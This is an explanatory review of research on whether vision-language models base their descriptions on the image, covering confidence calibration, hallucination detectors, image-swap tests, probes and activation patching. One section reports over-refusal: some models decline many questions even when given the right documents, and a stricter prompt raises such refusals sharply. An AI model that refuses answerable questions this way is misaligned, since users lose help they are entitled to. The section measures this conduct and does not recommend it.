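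Training can improve stated confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to give better confidence scores. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the training raised the area from 0.56 to 0.77 and reduced the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.08.

But the trained model's confidence hardly depended on its written reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the model's average confidence rose by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In smaller versions of both models, confidence didn't systematically fall after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". The confidence may still be well founded, because the model had the image even when the reasoning was hidden. But the final number isn't a reliable summary of how well the reasoning went.

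### Why a guess can have a high probability

*VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the support for a word in a caption into what the prompt and earlier words suggest and what the image adds, much like the earlier sum of gist and local evidence. Suppose the text gives "kettle" a probability of 0.60 and the image multiplies it by 1.5, giving 0.90. Later in the same caption, the text gives "shoe" a probability of 0.001 and the image multiplies it by 600, giving 0.60. The image supports "shoe" far more strongly, even though "kettle" has the higher probability. The factor of 1.5 for "kettle" could easily come from the gist of a kitchen.

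VisER is a way to score each object in a caption by the source of its support. It needs no extra training, but it does need access to the model's internal states, from which it calculates two scores:

- Visual evidence measures how well the word fits the overall context, and reduces that score if few image tokens resemble the word itself.
- Visual reliance is image support ÷ (image support + text support). Text support is the average similarity between the word and the most similar words earlier in the caption.

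The final score is a weighted average of the two. In one example, a model reported toothbrushes in a bathroom that had none; the word suited the scene, but its visual reliance was low. In another, a model reported a ski in a skateboarding picture. Poles and body posture gave the word high visual reliance, but there was little evidence of an actual ski.

On MSCOCO photographs, VisER separated real objects from invented ones with an average area of 0.85 for four older models. Token probability averaged 0.63, and the best earlier method averaged 0.81. For four other models, including Qwen2.5-VL, VisER averaged 0.82 and token probability averaged 0.66.

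This is a clear improvement at finding false objects. Whether VisER also finds true guesses is unknown, because the answer key counts every object that is present as a success. There are two reasons to doubt that it does. Text support covers only similar words earlier in the caption, so an object named in the first word has none, and its visual reliance is close to 1 however strongly the scene suggests it. Image tokens also carry context, so a token over a bare stove may resemble the word "kettle". A tester could find out by erasing real kettles from photographs and checking whether the kettles that models still report are those with low VisER scores.

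### Using more than the first word

Some detectors look only at the start of an answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, argue that signs of an error often appear later, and their method, Multi-Token Reliability Estimation, uses the first ten tokens. At each token, a small trained classifier takes the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary and estimates the probability p that the answer is reliable. The method then adds up the log-odds:

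total = sum of log [p ÷ (1 − p)] over the tokens

The method accepts the answer if the total is zero or more. If the first four estimates are 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.20, the total is 0.41 + 0.20 − 0.85 − 1.39 = −1.63, so the method rejects an answer it would have accepted using the first token alone.

When four models counted overlapping circles, a classifier that used more than the first token detected their errors best. Its area under the curve was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for a classifier that used only the first token and 0.69 for asking the models whether their answers were true. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, both classifiers scored 0.71.

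The classifier learns from answers already marked right or wrong, so it can succeed without detecting whether the model saw anything. In the circle test, for example, every picture contained three or four circles, so a classifier could learn that "five" is always wrong without learning how the model arrived at it. The four models had about 7 billion parameters and were already old in 2025. The method also needs token scores that many commercial services don't provide.

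### Asking several times

A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. The usual measure of agreement is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers that have the same meaning. Ten answers of "kettle" give an entropy of zero, while five of "kettle", three of "jug" and two of "saucepan" give 1.03 in natural logarithms.

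Agreement has the same weakness as probability. If the prior gives "kettle" a probability of 0.99, ten guesses will nearly always agree. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes how a model can repeat one answer about an ambiguous object, then vary between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket" once the image is slightly altered. It recommends altering only the image, because rewording the question mostly measures how sensitive the model is to wording.

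If a model's answer changes after a small alteration to the image, this suggests that the answer depended on the image but that the evidence was weak. Stable answers are harder to interpret. For example, a model will still report a kettle after a slight crop or blur if the kettle is clearly visible, but also if it is guessing from a strong prior.

### Declining to answer

A model can also show doubt by refusing to answer. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* with 2,775 questions that require outside knowledge, many of them about pictures. They told the models to rely on the documents supplied, which were sometimes the right ones and sometimes only misleading. A good model should answer in the first case and decline in the second.

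If a refusal counts as a hit when the documents are misleading and as a false alarm when they are right, one can calculate d′ and a criterion, c, for refusing. A negative c means the model refuses readily.

| Model | Declined, misleading documents | Declined, right documents | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 88.3% | 41.7% | 1.40 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 14.3% | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 26.3% | 1.34 | −0.04 |
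| Mistral Small 3.1 | 83.8% | 47.1% | 1.06 | −0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.7% | 5.1% | 0.54 | 1.36 |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were about equally good at telling when they had the evidence, but Opus 4 declined to answer more often. Counting only refusals when the documents are misleading therefore makes Opus 4 look much more careful than GPT-5. These models are now out of date.

Stricter instructions don't help much either. Moratelli and colleagues compared a prompt with no instruction to decline with one that told the model to refuse unless the documents fully supported an answer. Mistral Small 3.1's refusals rose from 58 to 98 percent with misleading documents, but they also rose from 17 to 90 percent when the right documents were mixed with misleading ones. Its d′ for declining fell from 1.15 to 0.82.

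These questions test whether a model notices that it lacks knowledge, and it might be better or worse at noticing a missing visual detail. To test this, someone could ask for the kettle's colour in photographs where the kettle is clear, blurred or hidden behind a pan, and compare how often the model refuses to answer.

### "Let me check the image again"

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often including a remark about looking at the image again. The remark alone is poor evidence that they did, since models also describe images they were never given. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after such a remark by swapping the image.

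They made 800 pairs of similar pictures, mostly diagrams, charts and maths problems, in which one detail changes the right answer. An angle might be 60 degrees in the first picture and 50 in the second. The test has four steps:

1. The model gets the first picture and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers add a sentence to the end of the model's text, in which it proposes to check the figure again.
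3. They replace the first picture with the second and have the model process everything from the start, so that the new picture is fully available.
4. The model continues from the added sentence, and they check whether its final answer is right for the second picture.

In a variant, the user sends a new message asking the model to check again. The table compares both versions with a case where the model sees only the second picture.

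| Model | Version | Second picture only | Swap, model's own remark | Swap, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Reasoning | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Standard | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Reasoning | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

All 15 models did much worse after the swap. Shi and colleagues report drops of up to 60 percentage points, but they measure from accuracy on the first pictures. Measured from accuracy on the second pictures, the largest drop is 56 points, from 76.0 to 19.6 percent for the reasoning version of ERNIE-4.5-VL.

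For six of the models, from three families, the same developer made both a reasoning and a standard version, and in each pair the reasoning version lost 1.5 to 2.6 times as many points. Two other reasoning models, which outside researchers built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost about as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself. The length of the earlier text seems to matter. With only the first quarter of the reasoning kept, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen model got about 68 percent right, twice its score with the full reasoning.

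The added sentence didn't cause the low scores, because swapping the picture where the model had written such a remark itself gave equally low scores for the reasoning versions and lower ones for the standard versions. The similarity of the pictures doesn't fully explain the failures either. With a completely unrelated second picture, the largest reasoning model detected the change 36 percent of the time after its own remark and 98 percent of the time after a user's request.

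The remark did increase attention to the image tokens in the middle layers that Shi and colleagues examined, but a user's request increased it more. Doubling the weight on the image tokens increased the smaller reasoning model's accuracy from 36.6 to 54.8 percent, so too little attention to the image probably explains part of the failure.

Pictures don't normally change in the middle of an answer, so a model may have good reason to rely on what it has already written. If it does, a sentence such as "I checked again and the angle is 60 degrees" adds almost no evidence beyond the first time it gave the figure.

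The swap doesn't show whether the model read the first picture or guessed. A model that still answers "60 degrees" after the swap may have read that angle correctly from the first picture, and the largest reasoning model got 89 percent of the first pictures right. But a model could also have guessed 60 degrees and repeated the guess. To tell reading from guessing, a tester has to change the picture before the model starts writing.

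The results also suggest that a tester can get a useful second look by asking for it in a new message or, to remove all influence of the earlier text, by repeating the question in a new conversation. A tester who asks in the same conversation should also ask when the picture hasn't changed and count how many right answers the model changes, because some models may change an answer just because someone questioned it.

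## Reading the model's internal states for the detail

A model that answers "no" when asked whether there is a kettle on the stove may not have encoded the kettle, or it may have encoded it but answered from its prior. The answer and confidence can be the same in both cases. If the model's weights can be downloaded, a tester can look for the kettle in the internal states, usually with a small trained classifier called a probe.

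### Training and checking a probe

An internal state is a list of numbers, often several thousand for each token at each layer. The most common probe, a logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

log-odds of a kettle = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here, h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe outputs "kettle" when the total is above zero. Simple probes give better evidence than powerful ones because a large enough classifier could detect the kettle even from the raw pixels, so its success wouldn't show that the model had detected it.

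1. Collect photographs with and without kettles, and have people label them.
2. Run the model on each photograph and save its states at one layer, averaged over all the image tokens or only those around the stove.
3. Fit the weights on most of the photographs.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on scenes that it didn't meet in training.
5. Repeat for the other layers, to find where the detail becomes readable and where it stops being so.

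Testing the probe on new scenes is essential because it can memorise the ones it was trained on. With 4,000 numbers per state and only 200 photographs, some set of weights will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazards on construction sites, probed all 32 blocks of Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder, its connector and all 28 decoder layers. The probe for how a worker and an excavator were related used 355 matched pairs of images. The study kept both images of a pair together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a scene. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), Chandhok, Fan and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels as a control. If a probe does well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, its success probably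 comes from the model's states and not from the probe's own capacity to learn.

### Why a kettle probe may only detect kitchens

A probe can pass these checks without detecting the kettle. Suppose half the photographs show a kettle, and kitchens make up 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. A probe that detects only kitchens will be 80 percent accurate on both old and new scenes.

A probe that seems to detect kettles may be relying on the text or the rest of the scene. To check, the tester can try to predict the labels from those alone. For the scene, the tester can train a second probe on the same photographs with the kettles covered, and with a similar patch covering part of each photograph that has no kettle. If the second probe does just as well, the first gave no evidence that the model encodes kettles.

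The tester should also use photographs in which the scene is a misleading clue to the detail, such as kitchens without kettles and beaches with kettles. A probe that detects only kitchens will get all of these wrong, while a probe that detects kettles should do about as well as before.

The background can contribute a lot to a probe's accuracy. Chandhok and colleagues reduced objects in photographs to silhouettes and measured how well probes on the vision encoder could identify them. For three models, the probes were 60 to 69 percent accurate with the original background and 44 to 51 percent with a white one, a difference of 16 to 18 percentage points.

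Reading only the tokens over an object doesn't exclude information about its surroundings. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested ten vision encoders and found that features taken from an object's own region also carried its surroundings, most of all for small objects. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compared the states over an object with and without the rest of the scene. Their average cosine similarity was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL, where 1 means the states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Some of the difference between the states may come from whatever replaced the background, because encoders mix even a neutral fill into the object's features.

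*Encoded but Unused* (2026) partly addresses this problem by training its object probe to distinguish the region inside an object from the region outside it in the same picture. Both regions share the picture's gist, so the probe can't use the gist alone to tell them apart. But a kettle probe trained this way could still learn to detect the top of a stove instead of the kettle. A better comparison is the same spot on a stove with no kettle.

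### Details that models encode but misreport

In the blue-banana pictures described earlier, a probe recovered the right colour even when the model gave the wrong one. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in tasks that depend almost entirely on vision. They paired several vision encoders with the same language model and left the encoders unchanged, so they could compare each full model with its own encoder.

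For most tasks, the researchers didn't need to train a probe. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and another has four, and the model must choose which of the four matches it. The researchers chose the one whose encoder features were most similar to those of the point in the first picture. For depth, they trained a small network on the encoder's features to estimate which of two objects was closer. The table shows the results for an encoder called DINOv2.

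| Task | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank image | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Match the same physical point | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Match similar parts of objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Match the art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |

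The full models often did little better with the picture than without it, and on some tasks they did worse, even though the image tokens still carried the information. Fu and colleagues repeated the direct readout on these tokens throughout the connector and the decoder, and it generally worked as well as before, except for some drops in the last layer. For most tasks, training the language part on 5,000 examples of the task helped more than training the encoder or the connector.

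The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full models. The direct readout is given the positions of the marked points, whereas a full model first has to find the dots and their letters in the picture. Training the language part increased attention to those points, so the full models may have done worse partly because they failed to find them. The tasks also don't test whether an object is present, and the models are old.

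Chandhok and colleagues tested details closer to those in a caption. This table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Detail | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Probe on decoder output | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Breed of dog | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Number of objects, from 1 to 4 | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
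| Arrangement of two objects | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The encoder clearly distinguishes dog breeds that the model can't name. The model may never have learned which name goes with which appearance, because only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds, whereas the probe learned from labelled dogs. A wrong name therefore doesn't show that a prior overruled the encoding. When a probe detects a detail that the model gets wrong, a tester should check whether the model can name that detail in an easy picture.

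### What the encoder knew about hallucinated objects

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether errors about which objects are present come from the vision encoder or the language decoder. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong in the random version of POPE. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions, so they could compare each picture directly with the phrase "A photo of a [object]". They counted the object as detected if the two were similar enough.

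The encoder was correct on 83.0 percent of these questions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect whether objects are present even when the full model hallucinates, and that hallucinations come mainly from the decoder's priors.

Their other figures don't support this conclusion well. The encoder detected 98.3 percent of the objects that were present, and 83.7 percent of its detections were right. These figures and the overall accuracy imply that the object was present in about 82 percent of the questions. In most of its errors on this set, LLaVA therefore denied an object that was there. Answering "present" every time would have been almost as accurate as the encoder.

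For absent objects, which are what matter for hallucination, the encoder was right only about 15 percent of the time. Its hit rate of 98 percent and false alarm rate of 85 percent give a d′ of about 1.1, so the similarity score carried some information, but the score is weak evidence that the encoder had registered that the objects were missing.

Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's answer probabilities with those its language model gave without the picture. The two were closer when LLaVA was wrong (a divergence of 0.11, where zero means identical) than when it was right (0.28). This fits their explanation that the text prior dominated, but it also fits a failure of the encoder, because weak visual evidence would leave the probabilities close to the text-only ones.

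### When the encoder seems to lack the detail

Sometimes the encoder does seem to be at fault. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained probes to detect objects such as pedestrians and traffic barrels at different distances. At 5 to 20 metres, accuracy was close to perfect by the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder. At 30 to 50 metres it was lower, and the gap arose inside the encoder. The cause is probably the object's size in the picture, since an object at 50 metres covers about a hundredth of the area it covers at 5 metres. Fu and colleagues likewise found that when a task couldn't easily be solved from InternVL's encoder features, the full model couldn't solve it either.

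But a failed probe doesn't prove that a detail is missing. Chandhok and colleagues attribute models' poor performance on spatial arrangement to the encoder, because their encoder probes got only about 50 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Yet a larger, 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74 percent of the same questions correctly. A language model without the pictures got 25.6 percent, so the wording of the questions can't explain the difference. LLaVA's decoder receives the picture only through the connector, where the probe for the larger model got 49 percent, so the image tokens must have contained more about the arrangement than the probe could detect.

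The likely reason is that the researchers averaged the features over the whole picture before training the probe. The average of the features for a cup and a plate contains little information about which was on the left. For a detail that depends on position, a tester should keep the tokens separate or train the probe on pairs of regions.

The driving study found a similar case in InternVL3.5. Distant objects became harder for the linear probe to read in the last few encoder layers, then easier again in the first few decoder layers. The decoder can't restore information that the encoder has lost, so some information about these objects must have survived in a form the probe couldn't read. The study suggests this happens because InternVL3.5 divides pictures into tiles and encodes each one separately.

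### Translating a state into words

A probe needs labelled pictures for every property, and the tester has to decide in advance what to look for. The Multimodal Concept Lens, which Huang and Wang introduced in November 2026, instead ranks the words in a model's vocabulary by how strongly an internal state points towards them.

The method starts with a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the model's final state would change if someone slightly changed each number in an earlier state. For a small change,

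change in final state ≈ J × change in earlier state

The Jacobian J depends on the picture and question. Huang and Wang average it over many examples, which leaves the effect that a state tends to have across contexts and gives one fixed table for each layer. They then score each word:

score of a word = u · Norm(J × h)

Here h is the state, Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and u is the list of numbers the model uses to score that word as its next output. If "kettle" ranks near the top, they count the concept as readable.

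This doesn't work well for image tokens without a correction, because words such as "photo" and "image" rank near the top for almost every picture. Huang and Wang therefore use reference centring, which subtracts the average state for a set of ordinary photographs before scoring. They tested it on 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, using the average state of the image tokens in a late decoder layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. The name of the main object reached the top ten for 0.8 percent of photographs without centring and 69.5 percent with it.

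They also mapped which words are most readable in each patch of a picture. In one desk scene, the most readable word in the patches over a plant pot was "cup" in a middle layer of the encoder and "plant" in a later one. A probe or lens can therefore suggest that a model misread an object that it identifies correctly a few layers later.

The readout just before the answer depends strongly on the question. When a picture showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right, asking about the left object made "cup" more readable than "book" in the middle-to-late layers of the decoder. Asking about the right object reversed the order. In many of these layers, "blue" was also more readable when the question was about the left object than when it was about the right, although neither question mentioned colour. Telling the model to ignore the book made "book" less readable.

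To test this more widely, Huang and Wang asked three questions about each of 100 photographs. Each question described a different object without naming it. They counted a photograph as a success at a given layer if the object described ranked above the other two for all three questions. Successes were close to zero in the early decoder layers and then rose sharply. They rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so most of the rise came from the photograph.

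When the picture comes before the question, the question changes only what later tokens take from the image tokens. The model may therefore have encoded a kettle even if "kettle" is hard to read from its internal state just before it answers a question about the window. A tester who wants to know what the model encoded should look at the internal states at the image tokens.

High ranks can also mislead. In one example about a skateboarding trick, the right answer, "grind", ranked first with the photograph, but it already ranked ninth with a blank image and no other evidence. A tester who counted any word in the top ten as seen would have credited the model with seeing the trick even when the image was blank.

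Related concepts cause another problem. Even a bicycle on a blank background may produce a state that points towards "riders" and "road", so the state over a bare stove could point towards "kettle". The lens therefore needs the same comparisons as a probe, with a grey image and with kitchens without a kettle.

### Looking for mirages with the image present

*Mirage Probes* (June 2026) examines whether models that describe missing images do something similar when the image is there, and whether a probe can detect it.

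The researchers took questions from medical and college-level benchmarks and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each one four times. A model answered every version with and without the image. They then labelled each answer given with the image:

- It counted as a mirage if the model gave the same answer without the image, in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the words of the two responses).
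- It counted as not a mirage if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty or said that it couldn't answer.
- They left out the remaining cases as ambiguous.

When different wordings of the same question produced both labels, one answer with each label formed a pair. Both answers concern the same image and nearly the same question, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

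The table shows accuracy for probes trained on these pairs, where guessing would give about 50 percent. The word-based classifier used only the text of the responses. The linear probe used the decoder's states with the image present. The difference probe used those states minus the states from the run without the image.

| Model | Benchmark | Word-based classifier | Linear probe | Difference probe |
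|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

On the radiology questions in VQA-RAD, the linear probe beat the word-based classifier by about 13 points for both models. Elsewhere the advantage was sometimes tiny, and there were only 18 examples for Ovis on MedXpertQA. For each linear and difference probe, the researchers tried three ways of averaging the states and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which will have raised the figures a little.

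The larger problem is that the label treats an unchanged answer as one that wasn't based on the image. Suppose a model reads every chest X-ray correctly and guesses "no pneumonia" when it has no image. If 60 percent of the X-rays show no pneumonia, 60 percent of its answers will be the same with and without the image. Those worded similarly in both cases will count as mirages, although the model read the X-ray each time it had one.

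The paired wordings don't remove this problem. Two wordings can get different labels even if the model used the image equally well with both, because one of them made the model detect that the image was missing in the run without it. The linear probe could then be measuring how readily a wording makes the model detect a missing image, which earlier experiments showed to be a separate skill.

The difference probe's high accuracy is even harder to interpret. The probe uses the model's states from the run without the image, and its label depends on the model's response in that same run, so it may only be detecting that the model declined to answer. The probe also has little practical use, because a tester who has already run the model without the image can compare the two responses directly.

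### False images inside the model

*Mirage Probes* proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the image and answers from the text. In the other, it forms false visual content internally and answers as if it were seeing that content. The conference abstract presents this split as an experimental finding, but the paper's limitations section calls it a hypothesis.

The main evidence is that the linear probes worked best on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98 percent of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages, compared with 58 percent for MMMU-Pro and 50 percent for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the wording of a question helped Ovis:

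help from the text = log P(right answer given the question) − log P(right answer given "What is the answer?")

The average was −0.41 for VQA-RAD, 0.30 for MedXpertQA and 1.20 for MMMU-Pro. If these are natural logarithms, the question typically multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 0.7, 1.3 and 3.3, respectively. The researchers argue that because the VQA-RAD questions reveal so little about the answer, the model must be making up an image to answer them.

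But a model can still easily guess the answer to a question that nobody can answer reliably without the image. It can answer "no" to a question about pneumonia because "no" is the usual answer, without forming any picture of a lung. One of the researchers' own tests also counts against the split between two kinds of mirage, at least if GPT-5-mini's judgements separate them. A probe trained only on questions that a person could answer from the text was 60.0 percent accurate on other questions like that and 61.4 percent accurate on questions that needed the image. If the two kinds of mirage had different internal signatures, the probe should have done worse on the questions that needed the image. The researchers conclude instead that models and people differ in which questions they need the image for.

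They found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the connector. This was inevitable for the paired answers, because both answers in a pair use the same image and the encoder never receives the question. They did find a signal in the decoder, and it was usually clearest when they averaged the decoder's states over the words of the response. The signal could therefore come from the way the model was answering as easily as from a false image.

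If false internal images occur, a model could accurately report what it represents and still be wrong about the picture. Suppose a model is given a picture of a bare stove and forms the state it would normally form for a red kettle. It then reports a red kettle, and would have reported a blue one if it had formed the state for a blue kettle. The report depends on the internal state, but the kettle isn't encoded in the sense used here, because the state doesn't come from a kettle in this image. A person who sees a pseudo-letter as a real letter may be in a similar position.

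The output of a kettle probe would match this model's report, so a match isn't enough to show that the model saw a kettle. The tester also has to compare the probe's output with the photograph.

The tester could use colour to distinguish a false image from a guess. They could train a probe to read the colours of real kettles, then apply it to pictures of kitchens where the model reports a kettle that isn't there. They would take the probe's reading before mentioning colour, then, in several new conversations, ask the model what colour the kettle is. If the model had formed a false image, the reading should predict its answers better than the colour it usually guesses, but no better if it were only guessing.

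### Readable details that the answer may not use

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that a detail is available in the model's internal states, not that the model uses it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* acknowledges this limit of its own probes and uses interventions to test separately whether the model uses the information they detect.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) compared probes that read the correct number of objects from a model's internal states with probes that read the number the model was going to give. The two kinds of probe relied on substantially different directions in those states. The correct count was readable, but largely not in the form that determined the answer.

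The kettle's shape might remain readable in the image tokens through every layer while the model writes "kettle" because the room is a kitchen. A probe for the kettle could be 99 percent accurate on this model and equally accurate on one whose caption depends on that shape. To tell these models apart, the tester has to change the internal state that encodes the kettle and check whether the caption changes.

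## Altering internal states to test what the description depends on

Suppose a model's caption for an image of a kitchen mentions a kettle. If the caption depends on the internal states that encode the kettle, replacing them with states that encode a saucepan while the model is running should change "kettle" to "saucepan", while replacing the states that encode the window should leave the word unchanged. If the model guessed the kettle from the kitchen, neither replacement should change the word.

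The tester should check whether the description names the object whose internal state they copied in. A description can stop mentioning the original object, such as a kettle, because the edit damaged the model, but a damaged model is unlikely to name exactly the new object.

### Copying states from a matched picture

The most common intervention is activation patching. It needs two photographs that differ only in the detail being tested, such as a kitchen with a kettle on the stove and the same kitchen with a saucepan instead.

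1. Give the model the saucepan photograph, ask "What is on the stove?" and save the decoder's states for the image tokens over the stove at one layer.
2. Give it the kettle photograph with the same question, and record its answer and probabilities.
3. Run the kettle photograph again. When the model reaches the chosen layer, overwrite its states over the stove with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new answer with the old one.
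5. Repeat this for other layers and in the opposite direction.

Copying all the image tokens where they enter the decoder amounts to showing the model the other photograph. Copying every token at a later layer, including those of the question, also practically guarantees the other photograph's answer, at least for a one-word reply, because the remaining layers then use only the copied states. The method adds to what image editing can show only when the tester copies some of the states and leaves the rest unchanged.

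The result also depends on which tokens the tester replaces and at which layer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that information about how objects are arranged moves from the image tokens to the text tokens in intermediate layers. A tester who replaced only the image tokens in later layers could wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on the picture.

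### Effect sizes and controls

To measure an effect, the tester can start with the log-odds of "saucepan" against "kettle". Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, use a restoration score, which is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copied states account for:

score = (log-odds after copying − log-odds before) ÷ (log-odds in the other run − log-odds before)

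Suppose the log-odds are −3 for the kettle photograph and +4 for the saucepan photograph. If copying the stove's states moves them from −3 to +2.6, the score is 5.6 ÷ 7 = 0.8 and the answer changes to "saucepan". If copying at another layer moves them only to −0.2, the score is 0.4 and the answer is still "kettle". The flip rate, the share of examples in which the answer changes, does not count this second effect, so a tester should report both the score and the flip rate.

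| Control | Expected result if the report depends on the stove's states |
|---|---|
| Copy the states over the window instead | The model still reports a kettle |
| Copy the stove from a second photograph of the same kettle | The model still reports a kettle |
| Move the stove's states equally far in a random direction | The model still reports a kettle |
| Copy the saucepan's states, then ask about the colour of the walls | The answer doesn't change |
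| Apply the same edit while the model describes unrelated pictures | The descriptions remain fluent and about as accurate |

The last control matters most for edits that a tester might apply to every picture, such as the two below.

### Adding a direction and disabling attention heads

Instead of copying states, a tester can add a concept to them. The tester averages the states for many pictures with kettles and subtracts the average for matched pictures without them. The result, d, is a direction that the tester can add to a state h with a chosen strength α:

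new state = h + αd

To remove the concept, the tester scales d to a length of 1, calls the result u, and subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

new state = h − (h · u)u

A random direction of equal size is an easy control to pass because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it will be almost at right angles to nearly everything the model uses. A harder control is a direction for toasters, made in the same way and scaled to the same length, which should make the model report toasters.

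Disabling attention heads tests a different part of the model. Each decoder layer has many heads, and each gathers information from other tokens using its own weights. A tester disables a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many inputs. This tests whether the answer needs that head, whereas copying a component's state tests whether the component is enough to produce the answer.

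### Swapping the country behind a flag

Huang and Wang used interventions to check whether a model uses the concepts that their Multimodal Concept Lens can read. In one example, they showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital. They also asked the same question about an Australian flag. They then took the part of the Canadian run's internal states that lay along a set of directions for the two countries and replaced it with the matching part from the Australian run. The answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra".

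In one experiment, researchers used pairs of flags from a set of 50 and replaced some of the directions in the model's internal state. When the question was which country the flag represented, replacing only the directions for the countries' names redirected nearly every answer. When the question was about the country's capital, replacing about eight directions per country, for various forms of its name, redirected fewer than half of the answers. Replacing five directions chosen because they best reconstructed the model's state redirected nearly all of them, so the number of directions replaced can't explain the difference.

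In the same kind of edit, the researchers replaced Ireland with Tunisia, and four of six answers about the country changed to the Tunisian ones. For example, the capital changed from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and the currency code from "EUR" to "TND". The answers about the internet domain and calling code did not change to the Tunisian ones.

One weakness is that the Australian run used the same question, so its later states probably contained "Canberra" as well as Australia. Huang and Wang excluded the directions for the capital's own name, but the remaining directions may overlap with those. A stricter test would take the Australian states from a run with a different question. A flag that fills the picture is also much easier to encode than a kettle at the back of a kitchen.

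### Disabling the heads that repeat a false number

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, asked models to describe one to five more objects than a picture contained. For a picture of three waterlilies, the prompt might be "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image." They used only pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly when asked a neutral question.

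The models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they increasingly repeated the false one, in up to 80 to 90 percent of cases. The researchers then disabled heads one at a time, ranked them by how often disabling each one restored the true number, and disabled the top few together.

| Result | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
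| Heads disabled | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Repeated the false number, before | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Repeated it with random heads disabled | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Repeated it with the chosen heads disabled | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gave the true number, before | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| Gave the true number with the chosen heads disabled | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The reduction was 41 to 54 percentage points, or 84 to 97 percent of the original rate. The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones, so the effect depends on which heads in those layers are disabled. Accuracy on the neutral counting question rose by 4 points for LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about 1 point for the others. Scores on POPE and on a broader benchmark, MM-Vet, changed by less than 2 points.

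When the prompt gave a false colour, disabling the same heads also reduced the share of responses that repeated it, from 99 to 5 percent for LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 percent for Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 percent for Janus-Pro.

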